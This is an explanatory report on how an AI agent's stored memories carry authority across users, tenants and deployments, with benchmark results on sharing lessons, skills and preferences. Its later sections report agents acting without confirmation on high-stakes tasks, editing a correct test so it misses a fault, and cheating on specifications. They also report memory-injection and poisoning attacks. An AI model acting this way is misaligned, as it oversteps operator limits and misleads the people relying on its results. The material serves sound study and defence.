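# Whose authority an AI agent's memory carries when it is reused for other users, sessions and deployments

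## How does something an agent learned for one user reach another?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, often with tools such as a database search or a payment system. Many agents start every task afresh, but others keep notes. A coding assistant may record a project's conventions over several weeks, and a customer-support agent may keep notes on one case across many sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on records from before the current task, whether or not it runs around the clock. Questions of authority arise when notes from work for one person influence what the agent does for someone else.

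### Principals and the instruction hierarchy

Economists use "principal" for a person who delegates a task to an agent. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language models. An AI agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it should act on, and it usually has several. The developer trains the model and sets its outer limits. The operator, a company or person, deploys the agent and gives it standing instructions, and users then talk to it. When an operator serves many organisations from one system, each organisation is a tenant, and its users and data share the system with those of other tenants.

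An instruction hierarchy ranks principals to determine whose instruction prevails when their instructions conflict. For example, if the operator requires a manager's approval for every refund and a user asks the agent to skip it, an agent that ranks operators above users keeps the approval step. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above those of "developers" (roughly, operators) and developers above users. The October 2026 revision left this order fundamentally unchanged, as Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

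A ranking of this sort works on instructions whose source is known. Stored notes are harder to rank because a note can appear in a conversation its author isn't part of. The hierarchy ranks authority, the power of a text to direct or permit an agent's action, which is separate from the text's truth or usefulness. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that an hour is free but not that the user intends to book it.

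### The path of a note

Suppose that a hosting company, which rents out servers and websites, runs a support agent for its many business customers. The hosting company is the operator, and each business is a tenant. Alice works at one of these businesses and asks the agent for a refund. While serving Alice, the agent stores a note for future use:

> Refunds need the order number first; for refunds under $200 skip the manager check, it is too slow.

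Later Bob, who works at another firm, asks the same agent for a refund.

The path from Alice to Bob begins with a transcript of Alice's messages, the agent's replies, and its tool calls and their results. Transcripts are long, so the system distils them, typically by instructing a language model to write down whatever will be useful later. The result may be a lesson, which is a general rule, fact or procedure that the agent keeps for reuse. It may also be a skill, which is a stored procedure, often with code, that the agent can load and follow. The refund note is a lesson. A skill from the same conversation might be a short script that looks up the order, checks the amount and calls the refund tool.

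Distillation drops context, often including who said what. A user's own statement and an unconfirmed report from a third party can both end up as "The user lives in Seattle", although only the user's statement would justify changing the user's profile. Zhan and colleagues measured how often this happens. They built 350 pairs of histories from 50 customer-service dialogues with airlines, shops and telephone companies. The histories in each pair differed only in the source of one claim. The user stated the claim in one history, while in the other it came from a source such as a tool or the assistant and the user never adopted it. They then ran seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from widely used products, on seven language models.

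In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than the source allowed. The other combination had no such memories because it stored none of the claims. Averaged over all combinations, the models stored the unauthorised claim in 26% of cases and overstated its authority in 17.8%, so about two thirds of the stored claims appeared more authoritative than they were. The researchers planted the claims themselves, so these rates measure how memory writers handle such claims but not how often the claims appear in real support work.

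After distillation, the system saves the text in a file, a database or a searchable index, sometimes with labels such as provenance and scope. Provenance is a record of who or what the text came from and how it changed on the way. Scope is the set of users, tasks, places and periods for which a memory may be used. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a private store for each user and a shared store. Every entry records when it was created, which user contributed it, which agents produced it and which resources, such as databases, those agents consulted.

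Ding and colleagues observe that memory systems often store a skill, a fact and a record of an event as the same kind of text entry, with only a tag to tell them apart. They coded 435 works for six properties of stored information and found that authority was covered least often, in 72 works.

A text becomes part of a shared memory once the agent may retrieve it while serving someone other than the person it was written for. Sharing can involve another round of rewriting. In ShareMem, a system described in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model first revises a user's own collection of lessons, then uses the accepted changes to add, replace or remove entries in a pool that serves all users. An entry in that pool may therefore draw on several people's conversations.

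When Bob writes a request, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists, and looks for stored entries with embeddings close to it. Rezazadeh and colleagues' system measures closeness by the angle between the lists, and fetches the best few matches from the user's own notes and the best few from other users' notes. ShareMem collects up to 25 candidates from each collection and passes at most five to the agent. A request for a refund has an embedding close to that of a note about refunds, so Alice's note is a likely match for Bob's request. The calculation compares subject matter and does not check whether Alice had any right to say what the note says.

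Finally, the software inserts the note into the model's context, the text the model reads before it replies. The operator's instructions, Bob's messages, tool results and retrieved notes are all in one sequence, separated only by headings, tags and message roles. The operator's software determines where the note goes, because memory is a feature of the product around the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same distinction between model and product.

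The usual message roles don't distinguish the current user from a different user on a different day. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models through interfaces that offered a single "user" role, so they had to write each speaker's name into the message text. They add that training also normally assumes a single user, whose wishes the model learns to satisfy. A sentence from one user, Alice, can therefore reach the model during another user Bob's conversation with nothing to identify it as hers.

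### What the refund note contains

Stored notes contain people's preferences, procedures for getting things done, and facts, such as that the hosting company bills on the first of the month. They also contain permissions, which allow the agent to take or skip a step when it otherwise could not.

Procedures, preferences and permissions do not transfer equally well between users. Hu and colleagues imagine employees of one organisation who all use the same coding agent. A procedure the agent worked out for one employee may help the rest, while that employee's preferences for naming variables may only annoy them. ShareMem therefore stores the procedure in a shared pool with a pointer to the preferences it depends on, which the agent then looks up in the receiving user's own memory. Permissions cannot be separated this easily, because a permission is valid only if the person who gave it had the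 authority to do so.

The refund note mixes three of these kinds in one sentence. "Refunds need the order number first" is a procedure. If the refund tool rejects requests that lack an order number, it will reject Bob's too, and anyone who doubts the rule can test it. "It is too slow" is Alice's opinion, which Bob may not share. "For refunds under $200 skip the manager check" is a permission, and Alice was not entitled to give it. The check belongs to the hosting company, which can decide whether to waive it for everybody, for one tenant or not at all. As a customer, Alice could only complain about the check or ask for an exception.

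Testing the permission would not make it valid either. If the agent skips the check and the refund goes through, that shows only that the software did not block it. The hosting company may still have wanted a manager to see the refund.

The wording makes all this hard to spot. The procedure and the waiver both read as working instructions, and the complaint about slowness at the end reads like a finding about how the process runs. The Agentic AI Foundation's overview, *Agent memory*, describes the same risk in coding tools, some of which keep instructions written by people and notes written by the agent in similar files. It warns that an observation can acquire more authority than it should have if the two are stored without a clear distinction, and argues that a note should not gain the standing of an approved instruction merely because it has persisted.

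How a memory is stored affects how much harm it can do. Ding and colleagues regard a corrupted skill as far more dangerous than a corrupted fact, because using a skill has consequences in the world. If the agent had turned Alice's conversation into a script, the only trace of the waiver might be a missing step, with no "too slow" to make a reader suspicious.

### The boundaries a note can cross

The most limited way to reuse a note is in a later session with the same user. When Alice comes back next month, the agent already knows to ask for the order number. Even then, a note can be too general. AAIF points out that a user who picks Python for one prototype has not declared a lasting preference for it. The later session also gives Alice no more right to the waiver than she had in the first.

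The note might also go further and reach another user, such as a colleague of Alice's with the same employer and the same contract with the hosting company. Some products, including GitHub's Copilot Memory for programmers, already share memory between users who are about this closely connected.

A note can also travel further, to other tenants and other deployments. A deployment is one installation of an agent with its own standing instructions. Bob belongs to another tenant, so any special terms Alice's firm has negotiated do not apply to him. But he uses the same deployment, so the advice about order numbers still holds. If the note moved to an agent at a different company, even that advice could be wrong, and the manager check might not exist there or might be a legal duty.

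Some memory software builds such boundaries into its storage. Mem0, one of the products AAIF describes, has separate layers for a conversation, a session, a user and an organisation. Text can also spread outside the official store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on agents with misaligned goals in their standing instructions. Some of them passed the goals on through shared files while the dedicated memory interface was switched off.

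### Influence and disclosure

Sharing memory can cause disclosure, where Bob learns something private about Alice, or influence, where something from Alice's conversation changes what the agent does for Bob. The two problems need different remedies. The security survey covers both and attributes one form of disclosure to pooled retrieval, in which a search for one user returns another user's entries. In the experiments it cites, which used synthetic users, either dividing the store by user or checking who owned each entry prevented this.

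The refund note contains no name, account or order, so Bob could read all of it without learning who Alice is. But it could still lead the agent to pay a refund that a manager would have denied. The reverse also happens. An agent might reveal Alice's address while handling Bob's refund exactly as the hosting company intended.

Protections against disclosure can therefore leave influence untouched. In Rezazadeh and colleagues' experiments, a language model redacts, anonymises or paraphrases entries before the system stores them. Applied to the refund note, that treatment could strip out any mention of Alice and keep the waiver. Their system also has a formal access rule. An agent *a* serving user *u* at time *t* may read an entry *m* only if

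A(*m*) ⊆ A(*u*, *t*) and R(*m*) ⊆ R(*a*, *t*).

Under this rule, the user must currently have access to every agent that helped produce the entry, and the serving agent must currently have access to every resource that went into it. Bob may use the support agent, and the support agent may use the refund system, so Alice's note passes. The rule determines what may be shown to whom, but not whether Alice could waive a manager's check.

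The note's first half might save Bob a failed attempt, so he could lose useful help if the note stays with Alice's records. How much help do users lose this way, and how often does a note from another user do harm instead? When the agent reads the waiver in Bob's conversation, does the waiver carry Alice's authority, Bob's, the hosting company's or none? If the note drew on remarks by several people, should it have only as much authority as the least trusted of them? The hosting company could presumably adopt the waiver as its own policy, but would that require a manager's signature, or would a long run of refunds without problems be enough? If the note were labeled with Alice as its source, would the agent keep the advice about order numbers and disregard the rest, or should the note never have left Alice's firm?

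## What is gained by sharing memory between users?

Operators share memory because different users' agents keep running into the same problems. Large companies often have internal programming languages that are missing from a language model's training data, so a coding agent has to learn them from the company's code and from its own failed attempts. If each agent's notes stay with one developer, the next developer's agent has to learn the same things again. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes how the software company SAP tries to prevent this with a shared memory. GitHub (2026) has also taken this approach with its Copilot agents.

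When a coding agent at SAP changes its notes on a project, a script asks the developer for permission to submit the change. Other software rewrites approved changes as questions and answers, screens them for duplicates and security problems, and offers the result to other developers' agents. By July 22, 2026, selected SAP teams had submitted 900 lessons, which yielded 1,144 memories. Dhanyamraju and Raghav had not yet measured whether agents write better code with the shared memories.

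To measure the gain from sharing, Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem on three benchmarks, comparing agents that share lessons with agents that remember only their own user's work.

### How ShareMem separates lessons from preferences

Every ShareMem user has a separate agent with two private stores. One holds lessons from that user's work, and the other holds the user's preferences, such as a seat class or a convention for naming functions. Every agent can also read a shared pool, which is meant to contain only lessons.

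ShareMem revises a user's own lessons first and then updates the shared pool. A language model makes the two decisions separately, so a lesson deleted from the user's store may survive in the pool. At both stages, ShareMem instructs the model to replace personal details with named placeholders. A lesson about ordering food might therefore tell the agent to look up the customer's allergies without listing anyone's.

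When Bob makes a request, the agent receives up to five lessons from his own store and the pool combined, with priority given to those from the closest setting. On web tasks, for example, lessons about the same website come before lessons about similar sites. The agent also receives up to ten of Bob's preferences and can search for more as it works. The software, not the model, determines whose preferences a search covers, so Bob's agent cannot look up Alice's.

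Refining lessons privately before sharing them kept the shared pools small. In a coding test with three groups of 20 users, the pools ended up with 40, 17 and 1 lessons. When the researchers skipped the private stage and wrote lessons to the pools directly from the sessions, the pools held 67, 79 and 82 lessons, and the agents scored 0.2 to 6 points lower.

### The gain over user-only memory

The three benchmarks test different skills:

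- **Mind2Web** consists of web tasks with recorded human solutions. At each recorded step, the agent has to choose the right element on the page and the right action, and "step success" is the share of steps where it gets both right. Hu and colleagues divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that nobody had lessons from the website they were being tested on, but another user did.
- **VitaBench 2.0** simulates 56 people who order deliveries, use local shops and book travel. The agent has to apply preferences that came up in earlier conversations. The score is the percentage of 771 subtasks completed in full, averaged over three attempts.
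- **MemoryCode** asks for code that follows rules the user gave in earlier sessions, and scores compliance from 0 to 100.

The table gives the scores with user-only memory, followed by the scores with ShareMem.

| Model | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.06 → 47.16 | 26.93 → 29.10 | 66.41 → 69.32 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.17 → 47.96 | 22.57 → 25.03 | 78.37 → 78.53 |
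| Gemma 4-26B | 40.67 → 43.13 | 18.33 → 19.67 | 56.24 → 57.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.29 → 47.64 | 21.88 → 23.13 | 68.07 → 69.01 |

ShareMem scored higher in all twelve comparisons. The gains were largest on Mind2Web, at 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, and DeepSeek's gain on MemoryCode was negligible.

On the two benchmarks that involve preferences, most of the improvement came from remembering the current user's preferences. Qwen completed 7.0% of VitaBench subtasks with no memory and 26.9% with only those preferences. Adding that user's own lessons made no difference, and adding other people's lessons raised the figure to 29.1%. An operator who has to choose between remembering each user's preferences and sharing lessons between users would do better to start with the preferences.

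### When other people's lessons help

Sharing memory helps most when a user has little relevant experience. Hu and colleagues showed this with Qwen by keeping the Mind2Web tasks the same and changing only which user each task belonged to. ShareMem beat user-only memory by 4.10 points when no user had lessons from the website they were working on, and by 1.30 points when users had such lessons for about half of their tasks. When users had them for 99% of their tasks, ShareMem scored 0.13 points lower than user-only memory.

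*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different memory system. Its experiment gave lessons from a simulated office worker's tasks, mostly email and news, to an agent serving a fan of games and music, and then did the reverse. Agents answered 72.0% of requests correctly without memory, 75.0% with the other user's lessons, and 78.0% with lessons from their own user's tasks. Agents that started with the other user's lessons and then kept learning reached 78.5%, hardly better than agents that had learned only from their own user. The other user's lessons therefore helped at first but added little once an agent had learned from its own user.

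The quality of the lessons also matters. The main Mind2Web experiment drew its lessons from human demonstrations, which a deployed agent would rarely have. When Hu and colleagues instead used recordings of agents attempting the same tasks, including their mistakes, step success fell by 5.90 points for ShareMem and by 1.53 for user-only memory.

User-only agents had less benefit to lose when the lessons got worse, because in this experiment they had lessons only from other websites, while the shared pool usually supplied lessons from the website in question. Hu and colleagues do not conclude that private memory copes better with bad lessons. Even so, the replacement removed nearly all of the advantage of sharing, leaving ShareMem at 40.70% and user-only memory at 40.39%.

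An operator can filter out bad runs, as the VitaBench experiment did by learning only from subtasks the agent had completed in full, but filtering leaves fewer lessons. In another Mind2Web experiment, agents started with empty stores and learned from their own runs. ShareMem led user-only memory by 0.7 points when a run needed at least half of its steps right to be admitted, and by 3.1 points when practically every step had to be right. The lead grew mainly because user-only memory did worse. Under the stricter filter, the private stores together covered about seven websites, compared with 15 for the shared pool. These filters relied on the benchmark's answer key, and an operator may have no equivalent for real work.

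### Sharing preferences as hints

ShareMem keeps preferences private, but Hu and colleagues tested a version called Share-all that also let agents retrieve other users' preferences. Both versions used the same kind of shared lessons. Share-all reserved at least seven of the ten preference slots for the current user where enough entries existed. Each borrowed preference carried a label naming its source user, and the prompt described it as a hint without authority. The VitaBench prompt also prohibited copying another user's exact preferences into final actions, and the MemoryCode prompt prohibited letting other users' rules override the current user's.

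Share-all scored lower on average than ShareMem for every model on both benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.2 points on VitaBench and 1.3 to 7.6 points on MemoryCode. With Gemma and Gemini on MemoryCode, Share-all did worse than giving agents only their own user's preferences and no lessons. Part of the loss may have come from other users' preferences taking up slots that the user's own could have filled. When the researchers stopped reserving slots and ranked all preferences by similarity, fewer than two of the ten belonged to the current user on average, and scores fell further.

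Besides the crowding, agents acted on other users' preferences. In one case, the current user's stored preference was milk tea with extra ice, but another user had once ordered the same drink hot. Qwen ordered it hot and attributed the choice to the current user's earlier preference. In another case, DeepSeek read that a different user preferred business class and booked a business-class flight for someone who should have had economy.

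Hu and colleagues audited failed tasks to find out how common this was. They counted a case only if the agent had used a specific value from another user's preferences that the current user's preferences did not support, and using that value directly caused the agent to break a requirement. A language model screened the failures and then judged each candidate three more times. The table shows the cases in which all three judgments agreed, as a share of the failed tasks where the agent had seen other users' preferences.

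| Model | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 2.44% | 1.30% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 4.88% | 0.33% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 1.18% | 10.69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.28% | 1.22% |
| All four | 3.45% (235 of 6,809) | 3.38% (166 of 4,904) |

If two of three judgments are enough, the overall rates rise to 4.02% and 5.53%, and Gemma's rate on MemoryCode rises to 17.13%. The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, one of the models under audit, and the researchers did not measure how many cases its first screening missed. Misuse explains only a small part of the failures, but it occurred in all four models despite the labels and explicit instructions. Since sharing preferences also lowered average scores, these experiments give an operator little reason to share them.

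### Other studies of pooled lessons and skills

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, reached a similar result with more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their system, MixUA, decides whether each lesson should be available to everyone, to one user, to one type of agent, or only to one user working with one agent. In the first round, simulated users gave rules for summary documents, such as a file name and a date format, and the agents had to remember them in later rounds.

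A single store open to everyone raised the pass rate by 11.5 points over no memory, but agents followed only 11% of the earlier preferences, the same as with no memory. Most of those preferences never entered the store, which was not given private material. When the researchers added that material, agents still followed only 15%. With the main versions of MixUA, the pass rate rose by 12.8 to 16.3 points and agents followed 80 to 90% of the preferences. Many tasks in this experiment were repeated, which makes memory look more useful than it would be for new work. On tasks no agent had attempted before, MixUA raised the pass rate by 10.1 points and the single store by 5.5.

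Sharing skills can also help. In *FederatedSkill*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had three agents send proposed changes to their skills to a server, which built a separate skill library for each agent. When all three agents ran the same model, their average success rate was 45.8%, compared with 37.4% for agents that learned alone. With three different models, the average gain was 5.8 points.

FederatedSkill also shows that procedures suit some recipients better than others. On five types of task, the separate libraries beat a single common skill by 9.8 to 12.2 points, although the agents differed in their models, not their users' tastes. Some agents got worse at particular tasks after sharing. For example, the model Kimi K2.5's success rate at auditing distribution centres fell from 75% to 50%.

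*P-FedSkill* (Lin, Ji and Ji, 2026) is more critical of FederatedSkill. Lin, Ji and Ji gave the same skill to several simulated clients and found that it did not help all of them. In their test on airline customer service, with tasks spread evenly among clients, FederatedSkill succeeded in 46.67% of tasks, while an agent without learned skills succeeded in 53.33%. All the airline scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so that gap may amount to a single task. In their five other comparisons, FederatedSkill matched or beat the agent without skills. Their own system, which selects skills for each client partly by how well those skills have worked, did better than both in all six comparisons.

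*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. It simulated eight users over six days. Every night the system proposed changes to a shared set of skills, tested them on that day's tasks, and kept those that performed better. Scores improved in all four reported categories, for example from 22.7% to 34.6% on search tasks. However, the paper compared later days with the first day, not with users who each improved their own skills, so some or all of the gain might have occurred without sharing.

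### Permissions inside procedures

Together, these experiments support sharing procedures between users and keeping personal preferences with their owner. They offer much less guidance on Alice's refund note, because skipping the manager check is both a step in a procedure and a permission. None of the studies varied whether the person a lesson came from was entitled to change a rule. They measured whether agents completed tasks, clicked the right things or followed the current user's wishes.

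ShareMem's prompts for VitaBench show how a waiver could get into the pool. They instruct the model to replace prices with blanks, which might turn Alice's "under $200" into a waiver with no fixed limit. They also instruct it to remove unnecessary confirmation steps when the task already authorises the action. That makes sense for a food order the customer has just requested, but for the refund note the model would have to judge whether the manager check is unnecessary, and Alice's conversation includes her complaint that the check is too slow.

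The prompts rank shared lessons below the current user's instructions and preferences, which would protect Bob if his request contradicted Alice's lesson. But Bob has probably said nothing about manager checks, so his request would not conflict with the waiver. The hosting company is the one with a reason to object, but the published prompts do not mention an operator's rules.

Testing skills before release, as SkillClaw does, might not catch a skipped approval. SkillClaw compares skills each night on task success and stability. A refund skill that skips the manager's approval could finish more tasks than one that waits for it, and would then replace the slower skill unless the test penalised the missing step. SAP's shared memory gives each entry a trust score based on its examples, caveats, age and votes from agents and people. That score may help an agent find useful advice, but a popular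 shortcut could score well even if its contributor had no right to authorise it. Dhanyamraju and Raghav want shared memories to remain advisory, with people approving any consequential change.

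## What goes wrong when one user's memory is applied to another?

One user's memory can harm another user even when everyone is honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. One user asks it to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers two and stores the exchange. Another user later asks the same question without the explanation. The agent reuses the first user's definition and answers two again, but the right answer is now zero because "last year" would ordinarily mean the calendar year.

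Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination. The definition was correct for the user who gave it and caused an error only when the agent applied it to someone else. The second user receives a plausible number and no sign that it is based on the first user's definition.

### The effect of a single earlier conversation

To measure contamination, Yang and colleagues ran the same task with and without one earlier user's interaction in memory. If *S* is the shared memory before that interaction and *S*⁺ is the memory after it, they compared

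f(*v*, *x*, R(*S*, *v*, *x*)) with f(*v*, *x*, R(*S*⁺, *v*, *x*)).

Here *v* is the later user, *x* is their request, R selects the part of the memory the agent sees, and f gives the agent's answer and actions. Only the memory differs between the two sides. A change counts as contamination if the added interaction caused it and it harms the later user's result.

They tested two systems. EHRAgent answers questions about health records by writing database code. Its memory holds past questions, some background knowledge for each, and the code that answered them. For every new question, it shows the model the four most similar records as examples. They ran it on two databases of intensive-care patients, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other system, from a framework called MURMUR, is an agent in a simulated Slack workspace. The full history of every user's conversations with the agent is always in its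 context.

The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand. Each was reasonable for the user who introduced it but wrong for certain later tasks. They sorted the conventions into three types:

- Some change the meaning of a request. A user who wants the five most frequent lab tests asks the agent to count microbiology cultures as lab tests. The agent then includes cultures in another user's list.
- Others change how the agent transforms data. A user wants a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who asks for a count gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
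- The rest change the procedure. While counting messages in Slack, the agent leaves out those with links because they are usually automated, and the user approves. The agent later leaves them out of a ranking that should include every message.

Contamination, meaning that an earlier user's interaction changed a later user's output, occurred in 59.6% of later users' runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% in Slack. For the clinical databases, the researchers checked the agent's answers against correct ones. For Slack, a language model judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the earlier user's convention. Some of the Slack failures were minor, such as an unwanted "Action item:" line at the end of a summary. More seriously, the agent once posted a survey in a channel with half as many members as the right one, because an earlier user had agreed that the larger channel was for official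 announcements.

The rates do not show how often contamination would happen in ordinary use. Each convention was paired with up to three existing test tasks on related subjects, all of which the agent could complete without the earlier interaction. EHRAgent's memory contained only five records, including the new one, and the agent retrieved four of them, so the convention was very likely to reach the model. With a large memory, the agent might retrieve other records instead. All the agents also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind current ones.

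Many of the errors would be hard for a user to notice, because the agent gave a wrong answer instead of visibly failing. On eICU, 98% of the contaminated runs gave a wrong answer and 2% gave none. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, 41% gave no answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the altered code broke more often on MIMIC-III, whereas on eICU it tended to run and return the wrong result.

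### Why cleaning the text leaves the convention in the code

Yang and colleagues also tested a cleaner that rewrites each interaction before it enters shared memory. The cleaner uses a language model instructed to keep the underlying task, the facts and the solution steps, and to remove local definitions, formatting rules and personal ways of working. If the model cannot safely separate the two kinds of content, the system stores nothing from that interaction. The cleaner does not change how the agent later retrieves or uses memories.

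The table shows contamination rates without the cleaner, followed by the rates with it.

| Dataset | Meaning | Data transformation | Procedure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |

The breakdown by type rests on very few examples, with only three conventions behind each Slack figure. The overall difference between Slack and the clinical databases is easier to explain. In Slack, a convention exists only as words in a conversation, so removing the words removes the convention. With the clinical databases, EHRAgent also stores the convention in the code that answered the first user's question.

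In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed between two measurements and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest of all the readings from the highest. The cleaner deleted the request about size from the stored question but left the code, so the record looked clean. When a later user asked the same question without that request, the agent copied the approach and answered 26 instead of −1. The code appears to have been wrong for the first user too, who should have received 1, so the later answer reflected the agent's own mistake as well as the first user's convention.

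Some conventions are easier to find in code than others. Rounding may take a single function call, which a program could detect and remove. But a procedure can determine which tables the code combines, the order it combines them in, and how it groups the results, so there may be no single line to delete. This is consistent with the small improvement for procedures on both databases.

The cleaner nearly eliminated data-transformation errors on eICU but left a rate of 47% on MIMIC-III, where the conventions were similar. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the agent relied on old code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and a typical question needs two or three of them, so new queries are harder to write and the agent is more likely to copy a stored one.

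The same problem could affect Alice's refund note. A cleaner might delete "skip the manager check" as a local instruction. But if the agent had already saved a refund script without the check, deleting the sentence would not restore it to the script. The study also did not measure how much useful information the cleaner removed, so an operator cannot use it to weigh that loss against the lower contamination rates.

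### Newer models and remembered permissions

Later studies have tested related failures on newer models. Hu and colleagues found misused preferences in their Share-all test, some of which closely resemble contamination in EHRAgent. For example, one user's function names had to end in "_y", but DeepSeek ended one in "chx" because another user wanted those letters in every function name.

The misuse rate in that test was much lower, about 3.4%, but this does not show that newer models have largely solved the problem. Yang and colleagues chose tasks that a stored convention could spoil and counted how often it did, whereas Hu and colleagues started with failures of every kind. The preferences in Share-all also carried source labels, unlike the records in EHRAgent.

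*MemDev-Bench* (2026) studied coding agents that learn from a software project's history. On 76 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, it found 115 failures by agents with memory in which a memory had visibly shaped the faulty decision or edit. Agents often followed a remembered solution without checking whether it fitted the new task. Some applied an old fix to the wrong component, and others extended it further than necessary. These memories came from project histories rather than other users, but the mistake is similar to misapplying another user's memory, because the agents treated what had worked before as right for the current task.

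Unlike these experiments, *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested a permission like the one in Alice's note, although the permission came from the same user the agent later served. Agents received minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it there was no need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

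The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task, where investigating would reveal a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The table shows how often agents acted without asking in 100 tasks from everyday life, including finance, housing and legal matters. Some agents received the full transcript of the chore instead of a note.

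| Model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Results on 100 high-stakes coding tasks were similar, and notes also made GPT-5.6 act unsafely more often. All the agents had a standing instruction to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted, but a remark about deleting a file was often enough to override it.

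Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways a memory can lead an agent to act without confirmation when that is not justified. The agent may write a note that is too broad, covering situations in which the original conversation did not justify skipping confirmation. It may also apply a memory more widely than the memory's wording allows. A transcript preserves the original conversation, so any unjustified action it causes must come from the second kind of error.

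Both kinds occurred. A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, usually by at least two steps on a five-step scale. But a note's breadth did not reliably predict what agents would do. Notes in the lower part of the scale led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. Narrowing the wording alone would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

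Remembered procedures caused similar trouble in another experiment. Agents first worked on tasks where the software tests were outdated and changing them was the right fix. They then worked on a program that wrongly gave administrator rights to anyone with an unknown role. A correct test had flagged this fault. In 33 of 60 runs, agents with notes from the earlier repairs changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with none of 15 runs without memory.

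Newer models were not always safer. On a separate benchmark where agents could pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes from the same kind of repair raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. Opus 4.7's rose by 19 percentage points, and Fable 5's barely changed.

Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out harmful effects and loaded the notes automatically, so their rates are not estimates for deployed products. Their experiments do suggest a problem with sharing memory between users. Agents applied a permission too broadly even when the current user had given it for a narrower purpose. Bob has given no permission at all, so his agent would have even less reason to think that a waiver from Alice's conversation applied to him.

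Bob's agent might also find nothing that contradicts the waiver. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested shared memory containing a false belief that no other entry contradicted. Agents with no other source of information almost always repeated it. Rules that kept out copied claims also kept out most of the true ones.

### When another user is hostile

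A shared agent also allows one user to mislead others on purpose. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can do this with only an ordinary user's access. In the attack, called MINJA, the attacker sends queries that cause the agent to store records that mislead it when it serves other people. Some early attacks on agent memory had assumed that the attacker could alter the stored records directly.

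*SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested EHRAgent, which Yang and colleagues had studied with honest users, against a hostile one. With the planted records in shared memory, the agent drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, though not all of that code would have run. With a check on whose authority each patient identifier came from turned off, 44.4% of the attacks were carried out, compared with none when it was on. Defences based on the content of memories filtered out nothing.

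A mix-up between patients could have serious consequences, yet the user might see only a normal-looking answer, like the user who got the wrong count for last year.

### Later sessions and stored skills

Other benchmarks from 2026 examine what happens after an attacker has planted text in an agent's memory. In the two described next, the attacker is an outsider whose text reaches the agent through a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the person harmed is usually the agent's own user. They do not show how easily a fellow user could plant the same text, but once it is in memory, the agent reads it the same way whoever wrote it.

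Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared three places where such text can survive: a session's conversation history, a memory that the agent searches, and a skill. They tested seven models with 1,896 cases in a simulated set of tools, covering harms such as unauthorised payments and leaked records. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, including a comparison in which the attack had to work within a single request.

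| What the attacker planted | Single request | Session history | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction for later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Skills were the most vulnerable overall, with attacks succeeding in 45.3% of cases. Planted instructions worked best in skills, perhaps because agents consult skills to decide what to do. False information worked best in session history. Results differed greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted instructions from session history in 9.3% of cases and from skills in 92.6%, while Llama 3.3 followed none from skills.

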